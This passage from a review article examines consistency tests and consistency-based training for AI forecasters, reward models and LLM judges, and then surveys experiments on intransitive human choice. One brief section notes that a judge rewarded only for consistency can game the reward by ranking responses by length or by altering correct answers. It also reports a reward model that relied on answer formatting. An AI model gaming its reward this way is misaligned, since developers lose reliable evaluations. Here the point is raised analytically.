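If violations located errors precisely, removing them should make forecasts much more accurate. Replacing inconsistent forecasts with the nearest consistent ones always lowers their total squared error, as long as the forecasts are about unconditional events and the tester knows how those events are logically related. For example, suppose a model gives rain a 50% chance and no rain a 60% chance. The nearest consistent forecasts are 45% and 55%. The total squared error falls from 0.61 to 0.605 if it rains, and from 0.41 to 0.405 if it stays dry.

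The gain is small, however, and applies only to the total error. If it rains, the squared error of the model's rain forecast rises from 0.25 to 0.30. This can happen because splitting the difference between two contradictory forecasts uses no information about which was better.

Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that makes corrections of this kind. It generates questions related to the one it must answer, asks GPT-4o-mini for a forecast on each, and adjusts the forecasts until they agree. The adjustment made the forecaster more consistent on the checks used to make it, but did not reliably improve accuracy or consistency on other checks.

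In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of correcting a more capable forecaster, GPT-5.1 with news search. For each question, they generated related questions whose probabilities had to add up to 1 or fall in a particular order. They knew only the original questions' outcomes, so they measured accuracy on those alone, where the guarantee about the total does not apply.

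| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of sums | Change in violations of order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving to the nearest consistent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| A language model with no extra training | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |
| Averaging ten forecasts of each question | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| A language model trained for the task | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |

Of the four methods, two removed every violation, and one of those two made the forecasts less accurate. The two most accurate methods left some violations in place, so choosing by consistency alone would produce a tie between the two least accurate.

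The trained model did best because it could judge which forecasts to trust when they contradicted each other. It read the reasoning behind each forecast as well as the number, and Yuan and colleagues trained it on real outcomes in addition to penalising inconsistency. Without the reasoning, its improvement in Brier score fell from 9.3% to 2.7%, about the same as the improvement from replacing the forecasts with the nearest consistent ones.

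### Rewording the responses

A scalar reward model cannot produce a cycle, but it can change its ranking of two responses when a tester rewords them. If rewording does not affect which response is better, a change in the ranking means exactly one of the two rankings is wrong. The tester can therefore calculate a minimum error rate without any labels. If the ranking changes for 20% of pairs, the model's average error rate over the two wordings is at least 10%. As with a cycle, the tester does not learn which ranking is wrong, and the test misses errors that the model makes on both wordings.

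*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 transformations to RewardBench, a labelled benchmark. Some were natural, such as paraphrases, typing errors and translation into Spanish and back, and others were artificial, such as wrapping the text in quotation marks. The study tested seven leading scalar reward models and three leading generative ones, which compare two responses directly. Accuracy fell substantially for both kinds of model and across all sizes, in many cases to below 50%.

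In the benchmark's mathematics problems, every correct response put its final answer in a box, and every incorrect one put it under a heading. One transformation swapped the two formats, and one model's accuracy fell from over 95% to 73%. The model had been relying partly on the format. Comparing its choices with the original labels could not reveal this, because the boxed response was always the correct one.

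The transformations also changed the models' ranking, and the scalar model with the highest original accuracy lost its lead under 18 of the 28. Not all of the transformations are pure consistency checks. For one, Wu and colleagues had to know which program was correct, because they added the comment "bad" to each of its lines and "good" to each line of the incorrect program.

Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores. For a prompt x, a response y with human score s, and a paraphrase y′, they minimised the average of

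(r(x, y) − s)² + α(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²

The first term rewards agreement with the human score, and the second penalises any difference between the model's scores for the two wordings. α is set to 10. The table compares this model's accuracy with that of a standard model trained on the same human scores.

| Category | Standard, original | Standard, transformed | Consistent, original | Consistent, transformed |
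|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

The more consistent model was less accurate on the original benchmark in every category, but more accurate on the transformed benchmark in every category except safety. The extra training text does not explain the whole effect, because a third model, trained on the same paraphrases as ordinary examples, lost more accuracy under the transformations than the consistent model in every category.

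The two benchmarks therefore favor different reward models, and the quality of the responses each model selects can help show which is better. Wu and colleagues used each reward model to pick the best of 64 responses, and also fine-tuned a language model on responses picked this way. The more consistent reward model led to better responses in every setting, winning up to 59% of comparisons. The judge was Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which had also written the paraphrases, so a test with human judges would be more convincing.

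### Contrasting instructions

An older test checks instead whether a reward model's scores change when the instruction changes in a way that matters. *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) pairs instructions that look alike but need different responses, such as a question about what RAM stands for in computing and one about what ROM stands for. A good reward model should score "Random Access Memory" higher for the first question and "Read-Only Memory" higher for the second.

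Reward models based on LLaMA-7B chose the right response only 53.6% of the time, barely better than chance. The researchers, voting in groups of three on 100 examples, were right 82.8% of the time. In a second version of the test, the model had to score a response higher when it was paired with its own instruction than with a similar one. Reward models were right 49.4% of the time and people 81.7%. This version is less fair to the models because standard training only compares responses to the same prompt, so it doesn't determine how rewards should differ between prompts.

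Shen and colleagues call this a measure of consistency, but it relies on labels, since the tester has to know which response belongs to which instruction. It is closer to an accuracy test on unusually difficult pairs. The reward models' weakness was not visible in their accuracy on standard preference pairs, which averaged 75.6%, and training that improved their scores on contrasting instructions did not raise that average.

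The improvement did carry over to a chatbot. Shen and colleagues trained a reward model on contrasting instructions from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, then trained one chatbot with it and another with a standard reward model. Human raters compared the chatbots' answers to 500 questions. They preferred the chatbot trained with the more consistent reward model 42.2% of the time and the other 31.1% of the time, and were unsure about the rest. The preferred chatbot's answers were rated more useful on average (57.8% against 50.9%) but hardly more factual (50.0% against 49.1%). The more consistent reward model had learned from a kind of labelled example that the standard one had not seen, so the gain may have come from those labels rather than from consistency.

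## Experiments that remove cycles or train for coherence

A developer who finds cycles in a judge's verdicts can remove them before using the verdicts to train a language model. *Taming the Judge* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way to do this during training. A later revision of the paper, titled *Voting with the Graph*, introduced the Cycle Incidence Rate and renamed the method Topological Consensus Rewards.

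### From verdicts to rewards

The language model in training writes several responses to each prompt, and a language-model judge compares them in pairs. Suppose there are five responses whose true order is A, B, C, D, E. The judge gets nine of the ten pairs right but prefers E to B. Two triples are then cyclic: B beats C, C beats E and E beats B, and the same happens with D in place of C. The method has four steps:

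1. Compare every pair. Each verdict becomes an arrow from the winner to the loser, and a tie produces no arrow.
2. Find an order that agrees with as many verdicts as possible. Here it is A, B, C, D, E, which agrees with nine of the ten.
3. Drop the verdicts that oppose this order, in this case only E over B.
4. Score each response by its wins minus its losses among the remaining verdicts.

| Response | All verdicts | Score | After dropping E over B | Score |
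|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 wins, 0 losses | 4 | 4 wins, 0 losses | 4 |
| B | 2 wins, 2 losses | 0 | 2 wins, 1 loss | 1 |
| C | 2 wins, 2 losses | 0 | 2 wins, 2 losses | 0 |
| D | 1 win, 3 losses | −2 | 1 win, 3 losses | −2 |
| E | 1 win, 3 losses | −2 | 0 wins, 3 losses | −3 |

The raw scores tie B with C and D with E, but the new scores rank both pairs correctly. Liu and colleagues then pass the scores to a standard training algorithm such as Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). GRPO subtracts the group's average score and divides by the standard deviation, so only the relative scores within a group matter. It then makes responses with above-average scores more likely.

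Finding the best order takes too long for large groups, so the revised paper uses a fast approximation. It repeatedly picks the response with the most wins minus losses among those still unplaced. In the example, it places A first, and then B and C tie. If it picks C and breaks the next tie in favour of D, it ends with the order A, C, D, E, B. That order discards two correct verdicts, B over C and B over D, and keeps the wrong one.

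A lone cycle of three responses is harder for any version of the method to handle. Each response has one win and one loss, so the raw scores are all zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Topological Consensus Rewards must drop one of the three verdicts to break the cycle, but it has no evidence about which is wrong. The remaining two verdicts then produce a full ranking.

### Why large errors lie on more cycles

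The method depends on wrong verdicts lying on more cycles than correct ones. To show that they do, Liu and colleagues assume that a true ranking exists and that the judge gets each pair right with the same probability p, independently of the other pairs.

Suppose the judge wrongly prefers a response to one ranked d places above it. Each of the d − 1 responses between them completes a cycle if the judge correctly ranks it below the better response and above the worse one, which happens with probability p². The wrong verdict therefore lies on an expected (d − 1)p² cycles of this kind. In the example, E is three ranks below B, and the two responses between them produce the two cycles.

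A correct verdict over the same distance forms a cycle with a response in between only if the judge makes two further errors, with probability (1 − p)². Both kinds of verdict can also form a cycle with a response outside the span, with probability p(1 − p). For n responses, the expected totals are:

Wrong verdict: (d − 1)p² + (n − d − 1)p(1 − p)

Correct verdict: (d − 1)(1 − p)² + (n − d − 1)p(1 − p)

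With ten responses and p = 0.9, these formulas give:

| Distance in ranks | Cycles through a wrong verdict | Cycles through a correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 1.44 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 3.60 | 0.40 |
| 9 | 6.48 | 0.08 |

Liu and colleagues write that wrong verdicts lie on more cycles than correct ones however far apart the two responses are in the ranking, but there is no difference when the responses are adjacent. Cycles therefore help find a verdict that puts the worst response above the best, but not one that swaps second and third place, and real judges make most of their mistakes on such close pairs.

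The method depends just as much on errors being independent. If the judge prefers E to B because E is the longest response, it will probably prefer E to C and D for the same reason, and neither cycle will form. Liu and colleagues define p as the chance that a verdict is free of random noise, not the chance that it is correct, so they do not expect the method to remove consistent biases. They acknowledge that real error rates vary with the prompt and the pair. In one part of the paper, they estimate that 50–70% of dropped verdicts are wrong, which is lower than the 85% in their simulations.

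### HodgeRank and the cyclic remainder

Liu and colleagues compared their method with others, including HodgeRank, which comes from *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*. HodgeRank keeps every comparison and splits the data into a part that fits a ranking and a part that forms cycles.

Suppose A beats B by 3 points, B beats C by 2, and A beats C by 2. If the margins came from a single score for each item, A would beat C by 5. To measure the inconsistency, we add up the margins around the loop from A to B to C and back to A: 3 + 2 − 2 = 3. This sum is called the curl. HodgeRank spreads it equally over the three comparisons and assigns what is left to the ranking:

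| Comparison | Observed margin | Ranking part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B over C | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C over A | −2 | −3 | 1 |

The ranking part adds up to zero around the loop, so it fits a single set of scores: 5/3 for A, −1/3 for B and −4/3 for C. The differences between these scores are the least-squares fit to the observed margins. The squared margins sum to 17, of which 14 comes from the ranking part and 3 from the remainder, so the ranking explains 82% of the total. The paper uses the size of the remainder to measure how far to trust the ranking.

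Margins can leave a large remainder without containing a cycle. The three margins above contain no cycle, since A beats both B and C, and B beats C. If the judge gives only verdicts, recorded as +1 or −1, even a transitive triple has a curl of 1 or −1, while a cycle has a curl of 3 or −3.

When the judge has compared every pair, an item's HodgeRank score is its total margin divided by the number of items, n. With verdicts instead of margins, the score is wins minus losses, divided by n. The five responses in the earlier example would score 0.8, 0, 0, −0.4 and −0.4, in the same proportions as their raw scores. Counting wins already cancels the cyclic part, so removing it first has no effect. HodgeRank is more useful when some pairs are missing and one item may have faced only weak opponents.

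### What the training runs found

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on 1,000 prompts from real conversations, with Qwen3-32B as the judge. They tested it on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, with GPT-4.1 judging the answers. In the first version of the paper, they reported each method's highest score at any point in two training runs, which favours methods with erratic scores. In the revised version, they used separate prompts to choose when to stop training, and reported the average and standard deviation of five runs.

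| Method | Treatment of verdicts | Overall | Code | Maths | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | Keeps them all | 51.6 ± 1.0 | 49.0 ± 1.6 | 47.0 ± 1.5 | 58.8 ± 1.3 |
| Random removal | Drops a random verdict from each cycle | 51.6 ± 0.9 | 49.8 ± 1.8 | 46.6 ± 1.3 | 58.4 ± 1.6 |
| Random reversal | Reverses a random verdict in each cycle | 51.0 ± 1.0 | 50.9 ± 1.4 | 45.1 ± 1.8 | 57.0 ± 1.2 |
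| Rank Centrality | Scores by a random walk between responses | 49.9 ± 0.8 | 50.0 ± 1.8 | 50.0 ± 1.4 | 49.8 ± 1.0 |
| Plackett–Luce | Fits Bradley–Terry scores | 51.5 ± 1.5 | 50.0 ± 1.6 | 47.4 ± 1.9 | 57.2 ± 0.9 |
| HodgeRank | Fits scores by least squares | 52.5 ± 1.0 | 51.6 ± 1.2 | 47.4 ± 1.3 | 58.4 ± 0.9 |
| Topological Consensus Rewards | Drops the verdicts that oppose the best order | 52.9 ± 1.1 | 53.2 ± 1.4 | 47.2 ± 1.4 | 58.3 ± 1.0 |

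With five runs per method, the difference between two overall averages has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so a gap of less than about 1.5 points is not statistically significant. The new method's leads of 0.4 points over HodgeRank and 1.3 over raw win rates are both smaller than that. Its lead of 1.9 over random reversal would be significant by itself, but not after correcting for six comparisons.

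Only the lead of 3.0 over Rank Centrality is clear, and that comparison may be faulty. In the paper's printed algorithm, the random walk moves from winners to losers and each response's reward is the share of time the walk spends there, so the weakest responses would get the highest rewards. If the training code did the same, a low score for Rank Centrality would be expected.

The poor result for reversal doesn't support Liu and colleagues' conclusion that cycles come from random noise rather than firm but mistaken beliefs. Reversal scored only 0.6 points below raw win rates, and it reversed a random verdict in each cycle rather than the one most likely to be wrong. Most verdicts in a cycle are correct, so reversing one at random should do harm whatever caused the cycle.

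HodgeRank's result gives a rough idea of how much scores vary by chance. If the judge declares no ties, HodgeRank scores and raw win rates are identical after GRPO rescales them. Yet HodgeRank scored 0.9 points higher than raw win rates overall and 2.6 higher on code. Either the treatment of ties matters a great deal, even though the prompt discouraged them, or repeated experiments with the same rewards can differ by this much. A separate table also hints at the second explanation, since raw win rates (50.6) and Topological Consensus Rewards (51.8) both score about a point lower there than in this comparison, with the same prompt, judge and model.

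That table is nonetheless the best evidence for the method, because it covers four judge prompts. The method beat raw win rates by 1.2, 1.2, 0.8 and 1.7 points. If the runs were independent, the average lead of 1.2 has a standard error of about 0.3, so a small gain is likely. The lead was smallest under the prompt that produced the fewest cycles. We would expect this if removing cycles caused the gain, but the leads are too close together to be confident that it did. Liu and colleagues also found a lead with each of three judges and for every group size from four to seven.

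The method beat raw win rates by 4.2 points on code in the comparison of seven methods, but scored slightly lower than they did on writing. This was unexpected, because Liu and colleagues expect the method to help most with subjective tasks, where judges are least consistent.

Another experiment shows that the absence of cycles is not enough to ensure the best result. Liu and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen3-8B with Skywork-Reward-V2, a scalar reward model, which cannot produce cycles. It scored 50.0 ± 0.3, compared with 52.5 ± 1.0 when trained with Topological Consensus Rewards and the Qwen3-32B judge. The difference is clear, but the judge was also much larger than the scalar reward model, so the comparison does not measure the effect of removing cycles.

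Pairwise rewards may help for reasons unrelated to consistency. The raw win-rate method comes from *Pref-GRPO* (2025), which trained image generators. Training directly on a reward model's scores made the images drift towards a dark style that the reward model scored highly. Converting the same scores into win rates, by counting how many other images each one outscored, made the drift much weaker. Neither the scores nor the win rates contained a cycle, and the conversion kept the order of the images but discarded the distances between their scores.

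### Cleaning a judge's training data

Developers often train a small judge on the verdicts of a larger one, and the small judge may inherit the larger one's contradictions. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELSPR*, tried to prevent this by filtering the verdicts before training. They had Qwen2.5-Max compare pairs of responses that 14 systems gave to AlpacaEval prompts, showing it each pair in both orders. If the verdict changed with the order, they recorded a tie.

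The filter finds groups of responses in which a chain of wins or ties leads from any member to any other. Within each group, it ranks the responses by how many others they beat or tie with, and keeps only the verdicts that agree with this ranking. About 80% of the data remained after filtering. Yu and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B on the full data and on the filtered data, and tested both versions on responses from seven other systems.

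| Measure | Full data | Filtered data |
|---|---|---|
| Responses in a non-transitive group | 64.3% | 50.5% |
| Agreement with the human majority | 66.5% | 67.1% |
| Rank correlation with human ranking of systems | 0.96 | 0.97 |

These figures are averages over five training sets. The large improvement in consistency depended on which verdicts the filter removed. When Yu and colleagues dropped a random 20% of the data instead, the share of responses in non-transitive groups hardly changed.

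Some of the improvement may come from reducing position bias instead of removing cycles. Suppose the teacher's verdict changes with the order of the responses for A and B, and for B and C, but it prefers A to C in both orders. The three responses form a non-transitive group even though there is no cycle of strict preferences. A and B each beat or tie with both of the other responses, and C ties with only one, so the new ranking ties A and B and puts C below them. The filter drops both verdicts on A and B, because each picks a winner where the new ranking has a tie, and it drops the verdict that prefers C to B, because the new ranking puts B higher. All three dropped verdicts, out of six, come from pairs on which the teacher was sensitive to order.

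The gain in agreement with people is too small to be sure of, since the human labels cover only about 650 questions. There was also little room for improvement, because human annotators agree with one another on only 65.7% of such comparisons. The small judge trained on filtered data was much more consistent than its teacher, Qwen2.5-Max, but agreed with people slightly less often. Qwen2.5-Max agreed with people 68.9% of the time, and 68.0% of its responses fell in non-transitive groups.

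Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning with Logic*, added new comparisons as well as correcting old ones. Annotators had compared summaries of the same text, and the researchers ranked each text's summaries by wins minus losses, divided by the number of comparisons. They then replaced the original labels with every comparison that the ranking implied. For example, if annotators had compared A with B and B with C, the new data could also include A against C.

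The original labels had no cycle in 98.4% of sets of five summaries, so Liu, Guo and colleagues reversed 10% of the labels at random to create errors for the method to fix. They trained Llama 3 8B on the damaged data, on the repaired data, and on a third version that also included questions about which summary was worse.

| Training data | Agreement with people | Sets of five without a cycle | Same verdict in both orders | "Better" and "worse" answers compatible |
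|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 81.1% | 70.2% | 63.8% |
| Damaged | 70.3% | 91.9% | 88.4% | 61.0% |
| Repaired | 70.1% | 95.4% | 91.2% | 60.8% |
| Repaired, with "worse" questions | 69.7% | 95.2% | 90.5% | 87.9% |

Repairing the data made the judge more consistent but did not make it agree more with people. A tenth of the labels the repair replaced had been deliberately reversed at random, which should be an ideal case for the method. One reason may be that ordinary training had already averaged out much of the damage, since the judge trained on damaged data had far fewer cycles than the untrained one. The test also used only 200 examples, so it could not have detected a small gain. The repaired data were twice as large, with 30,900 comparisons instead of 14,800, and that alone could explain some of the extra consistency.

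Making the judge consistent in one way did not make it consistent in another. It still gave incompatible answers to "which is better?" and "which is worse?" about 39% of the time until its training included both questions.

Greater consistency can be useful in itself when an algorithm relies on it. A sorting algorithm saves comparisons by assuming transitivity. If A beats B and B beats C, it ranks A above C without comparing them. Liu, Guo and colleagues used several models to sort summaries this way. Phi-3-mini agreed with people slightly less often than GPT-3.5-Turbo on single pairs, but had fewer cycles and produced slightly better rankings. Low accuracy can outweigh this advantage. Mistral 7B had fewer cycles than either, but it also had the lowest accuracy, and its rankings were the worst of the five models tested.

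The closest evidence for reward models comes from *T-pro 2.0* (2025), a report on a Russian-language model. Its developers trained a reward model partly on comparisons inferred by transitivity from tournaments between responses. When they removed the inferred comparisons, the reward model did worse on every measure they used. As with the repaired summaries, the inferred comparisons added data as well as consistency. They can also spread a judge's bias, such as a preference for long responses. The developers warn that an imbalance in response lengths appeared to give their reward model a length bias.

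A developer can instead train a model that can represent cycles, such as the one in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*.

### Rewarding a judge for consistency

Besides filtering the training data, a developer can reward the judge directly for giving compatible answers. *FairJudge* (2026) includes a GRPO training stage that rewards verdicts for staying the same across evaluation settings. *PreResQ-R1* (2025), which trains a model to judge visual quality, checks all three relations in a triple at once. It argues that rewards for single pairs can leave cycles in place.

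A judge rewarded only for consistency can earn that reward by ranking responses by length. It can also resolve a conflict between two of its answers by changing the correct one.

*Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) deals with the second problem by fixing the answers about single rules. Its judges decide whether a situation meets a whole set of rules, and that decision should follow from their decisions on each rule. Before training, the researchers ask the original model about each rule separately, twice per rule. The reward then depends on whether the judge's decision on the whole set fits these fixed answers. A penalty also discourages the judge from drifting from the original model when it sees a single rule. The judge can therefore earn the reward only by changing its overall decisions. This works as long as the original answers about single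 rules are reliable, which consistency checks cannot establish.

The researchers first tried supervised fine-tuning, in which the judge learns to imitate examples of consistent reasoning. This did not work well because the models contradicted themselves so often that it was hard to collect enough consistent examples.

### Training on artificial rational choices

Aguiar and Kashaev used training data rather than a penalty like Andrews's to teach coherence, and tested the result on people's real choices. They started with Chronos-2, Amazon's general-purpose model for forecasting sequences of numbers. They created 50,000 artificial shoppers, each with 50 budgets to divide among three goods. For each budget, a program drew a division at random and kept it only if it and the shopper's earlier purchases together satisfied GARP. The shoppers followed no particular utility function, so together they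 covered a wide range of rational behaviour.

The test data came from an experiment in which 154 people each made 50 choices between portfolios of three assets. The model took a person's first 35 choices and the prices in the later ones as input, and predicted what the person would buy. Aguiar and Kashaev measured the error as the distance between the predicted and actual quantities.

| Choices predicted | Random spending | Chronos-2 | After training on artificial shoppers | Reduction in error |
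|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next 1 | 31.5 | 20.5 | 14.1 | 31% |
| Next 5 | 30.0 | 17.0 | 14.0 | 17% |
| Next 10 | 29.8 | 16.8 | 13.9 | 17% |
| Next 15 | 30.0 | 17.3 | 14.2 | 18% |

Only 20 of the 154 people satisfied GARP, and the average CCEI across all 154 was 0.87. Training on perfectly coherent choices improved predictions even though most of these people were not perfectly coherent. Over ten choices, predictions improved for 121 people and got worse for 33. The trained model was somewhat more accurate for people with a higher CCEI (a correlation of 0.46), but Aguiar and Kashaev advise against using the index to decide whom to apply the model to.

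The experiment doesn't show that GARP caused the improvement, because the artificial shoppers also spent exactly 100 in every round, bought less of a good when it was expensive, and faced the same number of goods and rounds as the people in the experiment. Chronos-2 had been trained on general time series and may have learned little about budgets from them. A natural control would be to train another copy on shoppers who divide their budgets at random, without the GARP check. That copy would learn the arithmetic of a budget but nothing about coherent preferences. Without this control, we can't tell how much of the 17–31% improvement comes from learning budget arithmetic and how much from learning coherent preferences.

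Even if coherence caused the result, it would only partly apply to reward models. The result suggests that coherent preferences can be a useful starting assumption when there is little data about each person, even for people whose choices are sometimes incoherent. A scalar reward model already ranks the responses to one prompt coherently, so training it on artificial rational choices could add information only about relations between prompts, such as how its scores for advice to a shopper should change when prices change.

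The forecasting experiment also had ground truth. Aguiar and Kashaev knew what each person went on to buy, so they could count the 33 people for whom coherent training made predictions worse. A developer applying the same idea to a reward model would need held-out human labels to find the cases where it did harm.

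## Intransitive choice in experiments with people

Developers can use human labels to find errors that consistency checks miss, but people's choices can form cycles too. Psychologists and economists have studied such choices since the 1950s, mostly with gambles. They agree that cycles occur but disagree about the cause, which might be cyclic preferences, changes of mind or slips.

The mathematician Kenneth May reported an early experiment in 1954. He asked 62 college students to choose between imaginary marriage partners:

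- X was very intelligent, plain and well off.
- Y was intelligent, very good-looking and poor.
- Z was fairly intelligent, good-looking and rich.

Seventeen students preferred X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, each time choosing the partner who was better in two of the three respects. No student produced the reverse cycle, although random choices would produce both cycles equally often. But the students compared each pair only once, so May could not tell whether any of them would make the same choices again.

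### Tversky's gambles

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, looked for cycles that the same person would repeat. He used five gambles, each of which paid either a prize or nothing:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| B | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| C | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| D | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| E | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

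Participants saw the prize as a number and the chance of winning as the black part of a disc, so small differences in prize were easier to judge than small differences in chance. Tversky expected some people to choose the gamble with the bigger prize when two gambles were next to each other in the list, and the one with the better chance of winning when they were far apart.

Eighteen Harvard students took a short test, and Tversky invited back the eight whose choices fitted this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, they chose between every pair 20 times, with other gambles mixed in so that they would not remember their earlier choices. At the end of each session, they played one of their chosen gambles for real money. The first participant's choices were:

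| Difference in chance | Pairs | How often the participant took the bigger prize |
|---|---|---|
| 1/24 | A–B, B–C, C–D, D–E | 75%, 85%, 80%, 85% |
| 2/24 | A–C, B–D, C–E | 70%, 65%, 60% |
| 3/24 | A–D, B–E | 45%, 40% |
| 4/24 | A–E | 15% |

This person usually took the bigger prize unless the other gamble's chance of winning was at least 3/24 higher. A therefore beat B, B beat C, C beat D, and D beat E, but the person chose E over A 85% of the time. Each gamble beat two others, so five of the ten triples were cyclic, the maximum for five options. The coefficient of consistency is 0, whereas someone choosing by coin flip would average 0.5.

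Six of the eight participants had cycles in their majority choices, always in the predicted direction, and Tversky judged five of these results statistically significant. He had selected the participants for this pattern, so his results show that cycles can be stable but don't show that they are common.

The cycles also depended on the spacing of the gambles. Tversky gave the short test to 36 other students, and 13 of them showed the pattern with the original gambles. Only 6 did when he doubled the gaps between the chances of winning, and 8 did when he cut the gaps between the prizes from 25 cents to 10 cents.

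In another experiment, students chose between college applicants with scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skills. Tversky told them that intellectual ability mattered most, but that the scores might not be perfectly reliable. He kept the 15 of the 36 students who fitted the pattern and spaced the applicants' scores to suit them. About 31% of triples were cyclic, compared with 20% expected under the best-fitting model without majority cycles. Ignoring a small difference between unreliable scores is sensible, so a reasonable rule may have produced many of these cycles.

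### One attribute at a time

Tversky explained intransitive choices by proposing that people compare options one attribute at a time and ignore small differences. Under one such rule, which he called a lexicographic semiorder, people choose by the most important attribute if the options differ on it by more than some threshold, and otherwise by another attribute. Preferences can then form a cycle because several differences below the threshold add up to one above it.

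People can also produce cycles without ignoring anything. In Tversky's additive difference model, the chooser finds the difference between two options on each attribute, converts it into an advantage for one of them, and adds up the advantages. Suppose three written answers have these scores:

| Answer | Accuracy | Clarity |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 0 |

A difference in clarity counts for 1.5 times its size, and a difference in accuracy counts for its square. A is one point clearer than B but one point less accurate, so A beats B by 1.5 to 1. B differs from C in the same way and wins by the same margin. But A is two points clearer than C and two points less accurate, so C beats A by 4 to 3.

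Tversky proved that few versions of this model rule out cycles. With three or more attributes, a version rules them out only if every advantage is proportional to the difference that produced it. The choices are then the same as if the chooser had given each option an overall score and compared the scores. With two attributes, the advantages need not be proportional, but the same curve must relate advantage to difference for both attributes, apart from a change of units.

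Later evidence favours the additive difference model over the threshold rule. *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) found that the model better explained the choices of five of the six participants in Tversky's study who produced cycles. Birnbaum (2010) found few people whose choices fitted any lexicographic semiorder. People who produce cycles may therefore consider every attribute but not weigh differences in proportion to their size.

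### Cycles from changing rankings

Regenwetter and colleagues objected that even a stable majority cycle does not prove that anyone has cyclic preferences, because a person may follow different transitive rankings at different times. For example, an academic might choose the meeting place nearest to that day's class. Regenwetter and colleagues therefore tested whether each person's choices could come from a mixture of rankings. For five gambles, this means checking 20 triangle inequalities.

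Choice proportions based on 20 repetitions may break an inequality by chance. The test finds the mixture that best fits the observed data and calculates how often that mixture would produce data that fit at least as badly as the observed data. Tversky's first participant chose A over C 70% of the time, C over E 60%, and A over E 15%. This gives 0.70 + 0.60 − 0.15 = 1.15, which is above the inequality's limit of 1. This person's choices broke six inequalities in all, but the p-value was 0.34, so chance could easily explain them.

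Regenwetter and colleagues applied the test to Tversky's data, to 107 datasets that pooled choices across people, and to a new experiment with 18 students who were not selected for any pattern. Each student chose 20 times between every pair of gambles within each of three sets.

| Data | Cases that broke an inequality | Significant violations |
|---|---|---|
| Tversky's eight participants | 6 | 1 |
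| 107 pooled datasets | 12 | 4 |
| 18 students, Tversky's gambles with updated prizes | 4 | 1 |
| 18 students, gambles with equal average winnings | 8 | 1 |
| 18 students, gambles for gift certificates | 6 | 0 |

The same student produced both significant violations in the new experiment. A test at the 5% level could produce about this many false alarms, and Regenwetter and colleagues concluded there was little evidence of cyclic preferences.

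Counting cycles would not have singled out the student with significant violations. That student produced 29 and 46 cyclic triples out of 200 in the two sets of cash gambles, while another student produced 55 and passed the test.

In 1985, Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne showed that Tversky had also used the wrong distribution to test for majority cycles. After they corrected this, only one of his five significant results remained significant. Ranyard and colleagues used more accurate methods and found three significant results.

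The triangle test also misses people who have a cyclic preference but act on each part of it less than two-thirds of the time. Regenwetter and colleagues estimated that their test would detect 77% of violations, but they drew these at random from all possible violations. The estimate is a weaker guide to the test's power to detect a particular rule, such as the one that matches all ten of the first participant's majority choices.

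### What the proportions leave out

Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, agreed that the evidence against transitivity was weak but argued that choice proportions could not settle the question. Suppose someone compares A, B and C in 100 sessions. In 66 sessions, the person prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and in the other 34, all three preferences are reversed. The proportions are 0.66 for A over B, 0.66 for B over C, and 0.34 for A over C, which satisfy the triangle inequality even though the person's choices were cyclic in every session. Three transitive rankings in roughly equal shares would produce almost the same proportions. Only a record of which choices occurred together can distinguish the two cases, and no such record of Tversky's experiment survives.

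Birnbaum instead asks each question twice in a session. His model assumes that people's true preferences stay the same during the session, so if someone gives two different answers, one is an error. With an error rate of e, people reverse their answer 2e(1 − e) of the time, so a reversal rate of 18% implies an error rate of 10%. Once the error rates are known, he can use the model to estimate how many people have each pattern of preferences, including cyclic ones.

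Both methods rely on disputed assumptions. Regenwetter and colleagues assumed that a person's repeated choices are independent of one another, and Birnbaum presented evidence that they are not. In *Reply*, Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013) responded that his tests had unknown false-alarm rates and that their results did not replicate within participants. Birnbaum's own model treats every reversal as an error, but in *Deliberate Stochastic Choice*, Adamo and Coricelli found evidence that people sometimes vary their choices on purpose.

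The clearest cycles come from gambles that Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed to produce them. In one set, each gamble had three equally likely prizes, in pounds:

- X paid 15, 15 or 3.
- Y always paid 10.
- Z paid 27, 5 or 5.

Option X has a 2/3 chance of paying more than option Y, Y has a 2/3 chance of paying more than option Z, and Z has a 5/9 chance of paying more than X. Anyone who always picks the option more likely to pay more will therefore choose in a cycle. A hundred people made all three choices twice, for this set of options and ten others.

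Birnbaum (2020), in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, reports that 26 of the 100 people made the same cyclic choices both times for this set. If everyone had chosen at random, one or two would have. These people chose Y over X, Z over Y, and X over Z, which is the reverse of the cycle that picking the likelier winner would produce. Birnbaum notes that regret theory, in which people compare each outcome with what the other option would have paid, predicts this direction.

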